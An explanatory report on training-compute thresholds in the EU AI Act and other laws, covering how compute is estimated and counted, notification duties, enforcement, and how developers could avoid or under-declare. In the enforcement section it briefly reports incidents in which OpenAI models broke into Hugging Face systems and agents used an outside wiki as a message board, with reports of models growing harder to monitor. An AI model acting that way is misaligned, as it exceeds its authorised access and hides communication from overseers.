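# Training-compute thresholds in AI law and the incentive to under-declare training compute

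## What a training-compute threshold is

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations written into a law. If a developer uses more operations than that to train an AI model, the law presumes that the model may be dangerous, or puts extra duties on the developer, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for harmful abilities. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. A 2023 US executive order also set a threshold of 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

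Developers count their own training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared three jurisdictions and found that all of them rely on developers' self-reported figures and that none has an independent technical means of checking them. A developer whose model lands just above a threshold therefore has a reason to look for a lower number or invent one. How easily it can do either depends on what the number measures and how developers calculate it.

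### Operations and operations per second

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) performed during training. Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The speed of a chip or a cluster of chips is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of the A100, an older Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. In a week at full speed, it executes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

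Legal commentary often confuses total operations with operations per second. A client alert from a large law firm, Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act* (2026), gives the EU's thresholds in operations "per second", and SecurityWeek made the same mistake in a 2024 news story. The abbreviations are easy to mix up, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) warns that "FLOPs" is a plural while "FLOPS" is a speed. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP/s, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP/s would apply only to a developer with about ten billion H100s. As a total, 10^25 FLOP takes 10,000 of these chips about 29 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

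The 2023 executive order set thresholds for both total operations and operations per second, which probably added to the confusion between them. It required reporting for models above a total of 10^26 operations and for computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note from the law firm Fenwick, writes both units as "FLOPs". A cluster of that size running at full speed would reach the 10^26 total in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

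### What goes into the total

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training is the process of adjusting them. In pre-training, a language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The developer then usually trains the model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions, which is called fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are both forms of post-training. The developer can also use an existing model to generate text, called synthetic data, as training material for any of these stages. Generating this text takes computing operations too, although it doesn't change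 any parameters.

Sources disagree about which of these steps belong in the total. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory passage at the front of the law, also includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that this was a mistake, because the research linking compute to performance concerned only pre-training and because developers fine-tune the same model so many times that recounting would be a heavy burden. They added that the amounts were small, usually about 1 per cent of pre-training compute and, excluding one small robotics model, 14 per cent at most.

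That last reason is weaker now. Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, report in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that about 20 per cent of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went to post-training. They acknowledge that they probably would not have predicted this a year earlier. They propose counting all computation that contributes directly to updating the final model's parameters, including post-training.

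Generating training data can take far more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, searched through possible continuations before every move. Erben and colleagues estimate that this search took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, some 500 times more than the roughly 10^11 FLOP needed to train on the resulting move. Counting only the parameter updates would have missed nearly all of this compute. Whatever the rule on generated data, the count stops when training ends. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no regime that attaches a duty to the compute a finished model uses to answer its users.

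### Two ways to estimate it

A developer can estimate the total from the design of the model or from the hardware. The design-based estimate is a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations performed per parameter for each token the model processes in training. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, the computer multiplies the parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass works out how the error in the prediction would change if the parameter were a little larger or smaller. This adds four operations because it takes two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate values passed between the model's layers. The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

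GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, is a convenient example because OpenAI published the inputs to the calculation. It had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, gives 3.14 × 10^23 because it uses the more precise count of 174.6 billion parameters. Both figures are about a thirtieth of the current EU threshold.

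The formula is an approximation that ignores most of the computation for attention, the operation that relates the tokens of a text to one another. This computation grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, Erben and colleagues compare the short formula (3.8 × 10^25) with a detailed calculation (4.06 × 10^25) and find a gap of about 6 per cent. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. Reinforcement learning needs a larger multiplier because the model has to generate an answer before it can be trained on it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses 8 operations per parameter for each answer token, 2 for generation and 6 for training, and adds another 2 if a reference model also has to process the answer.

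The hardware-based estimate needs no knowledge of the model at all:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. It is typically between 20 and 60 per cent for language-model training, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute behind published models, gives the example of 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's old V100, at a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s and 30 per cent utilisation. With 86,400 seconds in a day, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The peak speed depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, so using the wrong line from the chip's datasheet puts the estimate off by a factor of two.

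Erben and colleagues compared the two methods in 23 cases where both were possible and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That is small compared with the tenfold gap between the EU's threshold and California's, but it matters for runs close to either one. A run near the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP could come out at 1.2 × 10^25 by one method and 0.86 × 10^25 by the other. A cloud company knows how many chips its customer rented and for how long, but usually only the developer knows the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the utilisation. Reporting utilisation as 20 per cent when it was really 60 would divide the compute estimate by three.

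### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators care about how dangerous a model is, but nobody can measure that before the model exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what people can measure. Compute is practical to measure because the developer fixes the number of parameters and tokens before the run begins and can estimate the total from them. With millions of dollars at stake, the developer will have made that estimate anyway.

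The expense also helps by keeping universities and small companies below the threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a 10^25-operation run and about $70 million for a 10^26-operation run. These 2024 figures assume a rental price that they call rather optimistic, and they exclude staff and earlier experiments. The protection weakens over time, because the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years.

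The most important reason, and the most contested, is that compute has tracked capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used in pre-training and the model's error in predicting text. Models with lower error also tend to do better at practical tasks. Heim and Koessler infer that a compute threshold is hard to dodge. A developer could tune a model to do badly on one test and lose little of value, but training with less compute produces a weaker model. The argument is sound for the compute a developer actually uses, but it doesn't stop the developer from misstating that amount. Heim and Koessler rely on outside checks for that, chiefly by cloud companies.

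They would use training compute only as a first filter. Because it is a cheap but crude measure, they think it should trigger only duties that are also fairly cheap and provisional. Crossing the threshold should bring a model to the regulator's attention and oblige the developer to evaluate it, and the results should determine which safeguards the model needs. They cite the EU's Digital Services Act, which uses a count of 45 million monthly users to identify the platforms that must assess their risks. They would allow a few precautions from the start, provided that the developer can drop them if the model proves harmless.

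Heim and Koessler acknowledge several weaknesses of compute as a proxy for risk. Compute correlates only loosely with prediction error, as does prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. On some tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, and some abilities seemed to appear in jumps. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, neither of which can be inferred from the model itself. Better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute, and post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Scaling laws describe patterns in past data, and a new way of building AI could break them, though Heim and Koessler expected any such change to be gradual. A year later Erben and colleagues wrote that the link between pre-training compute and capability had already weakened, but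 they still called compute the best proxy available before deployment.

Critics go further. Gupta and colleagues show that an image model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 on a standard test of picking out objects in pictures, while one with 3 billion scored 73.4. That comparison concerns size rather than compute, on one narrow task, so it is weak evidence against thresholds aimed at general-purpose models. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn make a stronger argument in *Beyond FLOPs*. They point to distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs and can acquire strong abilities with a fraction of the compute. They still want a bright line of some kind, because a vague test would leave developers guessing.

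A compute threshold can still work as a filter despite many such misses if the regulator has another way to bring a dangerous model under the rules. False compute figures are a harder problem, because the evaluations that might reveal an unexpectedly capable model begin only after the declared figure exceeds the threshold.

### Three ways to be below the line

Suppose a developer plans a model with 200 billion parameters and ten trillion training tokens. The design-based formula gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU threshold. The developer could end up declaring 9.6 × 10^24 instead in three different ways.

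The developer can stay below the threshold by using less compute. With eight trillion tokens, the actual total is 9.6 × 10^24. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn imagine developers who stop training at the threshold to avoid crossing it, and worry that the resulting models would be more error-prone.

The developer can count in a way that the rules allow. Suppose it trains on eight trillion tokens, six trillion of which were generated by an older model of the same size. Generating them took 2 × 200 billion × 6 trillion operations, or 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the rules count data generation, the total is back at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If they exclude it, the correct total is 9.6 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues expect every legal definition to reward designs that meet its wording but defeat its purpose.

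Or it can train on all ten trillion tokens and tell the regulator it used eight.

Under-declaring, in the strict sense, means reporting less training compute than the counting rules require. A developer that trains with less compute, or counts its compute in a way the rules allow, is lawfully avoiding the threshold, whatever its motive. A regulator who sees only the reported figure cannot tell which of the three the developer did.

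When rules are unclear, it is hard to tell a favourable count from a false one, even if all the facts are known. The EU recital lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards training compute. Erben and colleagues recommended leaving it out where other developers could reuse the data, while acknowledging that the recital suggests otherwise. A developer who followed their advice would declare 9.6 × 10^24 in good faith, which is a fifth too low under the recital's wording. To call that declaration false, the regulator would first have to show that the rule had only one reasonable reading.

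## The EU AI Act's 10^25 line and the duty to notify

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, is responsible for challenging a developer's compute figure, and in practice its AI Office does this. The Act requires only developers above the threshold to notify the Commission, so a developer that wrongly counts itself below the threshold will normally report nothing. The Commission would then have to work out for itself that a figure was missing.

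### Two thresholds

The Act's rules on models apply to general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition has no compute threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. GPT-3 used about three times as much. A model's actual abilities take precedence over the rule of thumb. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech.

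A company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market is the model's "provider", wherever the company is based. Providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

Article 51 adds an upper tier for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model is in this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can write further rules on how to measure high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP.

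The definition shifts as the most advanced models improve, but the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The most advanced models of 2026 are already far ahead of those of 2024, when the Act entered into force. As training runs grow, more of the models above the threshold will be ordinary ones. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, already reported a significant number of providers above it.

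The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### When and what to notify

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or it becomes clear that the model will. Providers usually know that a model will meet the threshold before it does, because they have to reserve chips long before a large run ends. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate their cumulative training compute before the main pre-training run begins. The developer in the earlier example, who planned to train on ten trillion tokens, would estimate 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Its two weeks would start then, even if training had not begun.

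A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its actual and expected compute, during training and for the rest of the model's life. The Commission regards everything the provider does to a model after the start of pre-training as part of the same model, including updates after release. Suppose the developer cuts its pre-training run to eight trillion tokens, or 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If post-training makes up 20 per cent of the total, as with DeepSeek-R1, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The developer would have to notify the Commission as soon as it could foresee this.

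In the notification, the provider states the amount of compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes how it estimated that amount, including any approximations. The estimation methods are not precise enough to support the second digit, so the description of the method is probably more useful than that digit to someone checking the number. The guidelines do not require training logs or cloud bills.

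Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation even below the threshold. It includes compute usage, according to WilmerHale, and the AI Office can demand to see it. But the Act exempts free and open-source models from this duty unless they are in the upper tier. An open-source developer that wrongly placed its model below 10^25 would therefore also wrongly conclude that it didn't have to keep the record that could reveal the mistake.

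A company that modifies someone else's model may also have to notify. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, the modifier becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original was in the upper tier, the new version is too, and the modifier must notify. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission thinks few modifications are currently this large.

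### The duties above the line

A provider that declares a low count would avoid the duties in Article 55. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. These duties last for the model's whole life. The Commission counts theft of the model's parameters as a serious incident, including cases where a model copies itself to an outside system.

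Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the code, and it may reduce a fine based on what they have done under the code. Providers that don't sign have to explain their own methods of complying and can expect more questions.

### Contesting the presumption

A provider can submit arguments with its notification that its model is an exception. The most direct argument is that the model is not among the most advanced and so lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider must supply the evidence. The European Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of training examples. The Commission then judges whether the arguments are substantial enough to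 call the presumption "manifestly" into question. It also considers how far the model is above the threshold, so a provider should find it easier to argue for an exception at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than at 8 × 10^25.

A provider cannot justify an exception by pointing to safeguards, such as having trained the model to refuse dangerous requests or planning to put filters around it. In the Commission's view, the model still poses systemic risks that someone must keep assessing and reducing. The provider can count the safeguards towards its duties under Article 55. If they were also grounds for leaving the tier, a provider could leave because of its safeguards and then have no duty under that article to maintain them.

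The duties still apply while a provider contests the classification. If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. A rejection confirms that the duties have applied since the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially, or if the information behind the decision proves substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

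A developer with a mediocre model just over the threshold can lawfully do this instead of under-declaring its compute. The option is burdensome, though, because the developer has to tell the Commission a good deal about the model and carry out the full duties while it waits for a decision.

### Designation

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP for the upper tier, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. The panel is new and held its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

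Annex XIII of the Act sets out the criteria for designation. *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the model's reach in the EU market. The European Commission, in its answers to common questions, also mentions scalability and access to tools. The duties start when the Commission informs the provider of the designation. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only for reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission refuses, the provider can ask again six months later.

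The Commission can also designate a model if its provider was required to notify and did not. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition in Article 51, so a provider that delayed notification for a year would be a year behind on its evaluations and incident reports. It could also be fined for failing to notify.

Because the Act provides two grounds, compute and capabilities, the Commission can designate a model for its capabilities when it suspects but cannot prove that the provider under-counted its training compute. The Commission would then not have to argue about what the recital means by synthetic data, but the duties would apply only from the designation onward, and the provider would avoid any penalty for failing to notify. The Commission would also need to know enough about the model to judge its capabilities. The power to designate took effect on 2 August 2025,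 a year before the power to fine.

### Powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. Article 91 allows it to request documents and information. If a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission can also fine a provider for a false, incomplete or misleading answer (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

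That power matters for compute figures because a developer that has sent no notification has made no statement to the Commission, and can later say that it miscounted or read the rules differently. A formal request for its parameter count, token count and method would oblige it to put specific facts in writing. Lying about them would be an offence in itself, whatever the right reading of the counting rules, though the Commission would still need evidence that the answer was false.

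Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model and demand access to it. Its request must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing. A regulation on the procedure entered into force on 10 August 2026. It covers the technical means of access and the appointment of independent experts, among other things, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under an earlier draft, the Commission could have required access to source code, the model's parameters and the infrastructure hosting it, according to the law firm CMS. With access to the parameters, the Commission could count them and so check one of the two inputs to the design-based estimate. It could not determine the other input, the number of training tokens, from the parameters. Tests might show that a model was surprisingly capable for its declared compute,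 but a better algorithm could explain that just as well as a false figure could.

Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to carry out neglected duties, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen explains that the Commission will usually hold a structured dialogue first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

Fines under Article 101 can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Before fining a provider, the Commission must present its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, as the European Commission's *Article 101* sets out. How much these fines deter a developer from declaring a false figure depends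 on what it would gain and how likely it is to be caught.

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027.

### Models that stay inside the company

Whether a developer has to notify the Commission may depend on what it does with the model. The duties apply to providers, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On the simplest reading, a company could train a model with ten times the threshold compute, let only its own staff use it, and have no obligations to the Commission.

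The European Commission reads the Act more broadly. Its examples of placing a model on the market include using the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Some cases are still unclear. For example, a company might use a large private model to write training data for a smaller model that it sells. The company would probably call the large model a research tool, while the Commission could call it essential to the product.

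In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four readings of Article 2(1) that would bring internal models within the Act. The memorandum then tests them against possible objections, especially the exception for scientific research and development in Article 2(6), and suggests a way to read the provisions as complementary.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that existed only inside the company. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act just because they keep it in-house. Lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) argue that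 the research exemption puts testing outside the Act. The Commission's guidelines support its broader reading of the Act, but they do not bind the Court of Justice.

This uncertainty weakens the rule about notifying before training. The Commission expects a notification from a provider that trains a model "with a view to placing" it on the market. A developer that calls its run research can argue that it has no such intention yet, and put off the notification until it decides on a release. Even if its compute figure is accurate, the Commission won't have it during the months when the developer is training and testing the model.

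### The record up to December 2026

There appears to be no public case of under-declaration under the Act, and the Commission does not appear to have designated any model because its provider failed to notify. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, but no such list seems to be public, which makes it hard for outsiders to spot a model that should be on it but isn't. The 10^25 threshold also appears to be unchanged, even after the AI Omnibus, a set of 2026 amendments that added a prohibited practice and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems.

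None of this is good evidence that developers count compute honestly. The Commission has had the powers to investigate and fine for four months and has so far used them mainly for other matters. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevented theft of their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

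The hacking incidents then took up much of the Commission's attention. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could recall a model, which Cornelißen describes as the first public mention of a recall in connection with specific incidents. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's account of the Euronews story, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

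One of those incidents shows how much the Commission depends on what companies choose to tell it. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. According to press reports that Cornelißen cites, the company's leadership had known for weeks. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI did file a report, but the Commission would not say when. Outsiders could notice what happened in that case, but they can see much less of a training run in a private data centre.

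The Commission has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which might bring a false figure to light. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted in October that the Commission has also faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. The following month, three civil-society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and a group of researchers argued in a letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, giving compute use as one of two examples.

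## How the EU guidelines count compute, with a worked example

The AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP but includes little detail on how to count compute. Recital 111 gives a few examples and describes what counts only in general terms, as activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The detailed rules are in an annex of a few pages to the European Commission's guidelines. A developer near the threshold can fall above or below it depending on how the developer interprets a single line of the annex.

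The official copy of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is dated 18 July 2025 and is available in all 24 EU languages. No later version appears to have replaced it. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives two 2026 dates for the guidelines, but these are probably mistakes because it describes the content of the 2025 text. The AI Office has also published answers to common questions about general-purpose models. CADE Project's summary, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, mentions compute thresholds but no new counting rule.

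### What providers must count

The European Commission gives "training compute" two meanings. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it means only the compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. To determine whether its model is in the upper tier, a provider has to work out a broader figure, the cumulative training compute. This includes, as a general rule, all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The Commission settles several cases but doesn't list every activity that the rule covers, because training methods vary too much and change too quickly.

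Compute that contributes directly to parameter updates always counts toward the total, however small the amount. This includes compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and the updates in reinforcement learning.

If synthetic data is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the compute from the forward passes that generated it, including those for samples it later discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. It must count the compute for all 100, because it could not have selected the 10 without generating the rest.

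Erben and colleagues had advised leaving out most synthetic data, partly because of this kind of filtering. One developer might keep the best of 10 generated answers and another the best of 100, so the compute behind each kept sample depends on how strict the filter is. The Commission's rule avoids this problem by using the total number of tokens generated, but it works only if the developer has recorded how much it discarded.

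Providers must also count the compute used to produce any existing parameters they build into the model, whether by merging models, averaging their parameters or starting training from an older model. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^24 FLOP on a base model, trains two copies of it further on different data at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP each, and averages the results. If the developer counts the shared base once, as Erben and colleagues recommend, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. This is over the threshold, although each copy alone would total only 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

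Erben and colleagues proposed a more lenient rule for models assembled from other models, which would count only the compute of the largest one. If a developer combines ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into a mixture-of-experts model, the total is 10^26 FLOP, but their rule would count only 10^25. They acknowledged that a developer could exploit this by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's text does not include this rule.

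### What providers can leave out

The European Commission gives six examples of compute that providers need not count, and notes that the list may change as the technology does:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses);
- work that improves the model only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research into better training methods, or failed experiments in generating data whose results the developer discards;
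- training the parent model in distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning;
- recomputing activations to save memory.

Activations are the intermediate values that a model calculates in the forward pass and uses again in the backward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. If the chips repeat the entire forward pass, they perform 8 operations per parameter for each token instead of 6, but the extra 2 do not count toward training compute under the guidelines.

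The exclusion for auxiliary models covers training them but does not mention running them. A reward model's scores influence how the main model's parameters change, so the general rule seems to include the compute used to produce those scores. Erben and colleagues recommend counting it when the auxiliary model is specific to the training run, and they show that the amount can be tiny. In one stage of training Tülu 405B, the research institute AllenAI trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers and used an unchanged copy as a baseline. Training on about 150 million tokens and running the copy over them took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for training the underlying model. Scoring takes much more compute if a developer uses a large model to filter trillions of generated tokens.

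### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with 90 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The design-based formula gives 6 × 90 billion × 15 trillion = 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

Two trillion of the training tokens are synthetic. The developer used an older model with 300 billion parameters to generate ten trillion tokens, kept the best fifth and published none of them. At 2 operations per parameter for each token, generating all ten trillion took 2 × 300 billion × 10 trillion = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The two trillion that the developer kept account for 1.2 × 10^24 of this.

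| What the developer counts | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training only | 8.1 × 10^24 |
| Training and generating the kept tokens | 9.3 × 10^24 |
| Training and generating all the tokens | 1.41 × 10^25 |

Under the guidelines, the correct total is 1.41 × 10^25, and the developer has to notify the Commission. A developer that followed the recital but overlooked the sentence about discarded data would calculate 9.3 × 10^24 and conclude that it did not have to notify the Commission.

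The lowest figure, 8.1 × 10^24, is also correct for training compute in the narrower sense, which counts only the compute used for parameter updates. An official who found this figure in a company's records would need to check which of the two quantities the company meant before calling it false.

If the developer made all ten trillion synthetic tokens public, it could leave out the compute used to generate them, and the cumulative total would fall to 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the same model. The European Commission justifies this exclusion on the grounds that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That makes sense for a developer that collects text from the web without knowing where it came from, but the wording also covers a developer that generated the data itself and knows how much compute that took, for which the justification is weaker.

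If the developer published only the two trillion tokens it kept, it would be unclear whether the compute used to generate the other eight trillion counts. The rule on discarded samples applies to a model trained on data that is not public. This model's synthetic training data would be public, but the discarded tokens would still be private. Generating them took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so the total is 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP excluding them and 1.29 × 10^25 FLOP including them.

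The training part of the calculation can also go wrong if it uses the size of the dataset. The formula needs the number of tokens the model processes, which is larger if the model goes through the data more than once. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which makes about ten trillion training tokens and roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting the dataset only once would give 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

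Very long texts are another source of error, because the formula leaves out most of the computation for attention. The European Commission allows the formula for dense models with far more parameters than one twelfth of the input's length in tokens. Practically every language model meets this condition, since one twelfth of a 131,000-token input is only about 11,000. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which the Commission cites for the formula, applies the condition to the width of the model's layers, typically a few thousand, so the Commission probably copied it incorrectly. Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula for models that train mainly on sequences of more than 100,000 tokens. A developer that used the simpler formula for such a model would undercount its training compute, and could cite the guidelines in its defence.

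### The same threshold by the hardware method

Providers can choose the hardware-based method instead. Suppose another developer ran 4,000 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, for 70 days. Seventy days is 6,048,000 seconds, so at full speed the chips would have executed 4,000 × 6,048,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 2.39 × 10^25 FLOP. At a utilisation of 40 per cent, the total is 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and at 45 per cent it is 1.08 × 10^25. The run crosses the 10^25 threshold at just under 42 per cent utilisation.

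The developer has to estimate utilisation before the run, but can calculate it afterwards from the number of tokens the cluster processed per second. The usual range of 20 to 60 per cent would put this run between 4.8 × 10^24 and 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP, so an estimate based only on that range would be almost useless. Test runs on the same cluster would narrow the range considerably.

In two of its examples, the European Commission itself had to assume a utilisation rate, because it knew only how many hours the chips had run. It used 50 per cent and gave no reason. One example is an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. At 50 per cent utilisation, its training compute is about 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just over the indicative threshold for general-purpose models, but at 45 per cent it would have been just under. At 50 per cent utilisation, the 4,000 H100s in the example above would have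 executed 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the cluster contains different kinds of chips, the provider uses a weighted average of their peak speeds. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

Hardware totals include work that the provider need not count. If the developer of the 90-billion-parameter model recomputed all its activations, its chips would have executed 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP for training alone, and the developer could subtract the 2.7 × 10^24 used for recomputation. But as Erben and colleagues point out, hardware records can't be used to tell which operations belonged to which technique when several run on the same chips. The developer would have to calculate the deduction from the model's design, and anyone checking the result would need to know that design too. The hardware method also covers only chips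 that the developer can monitor. If the developer generated its synthetic data on another cluster, it has to add that compute separately.

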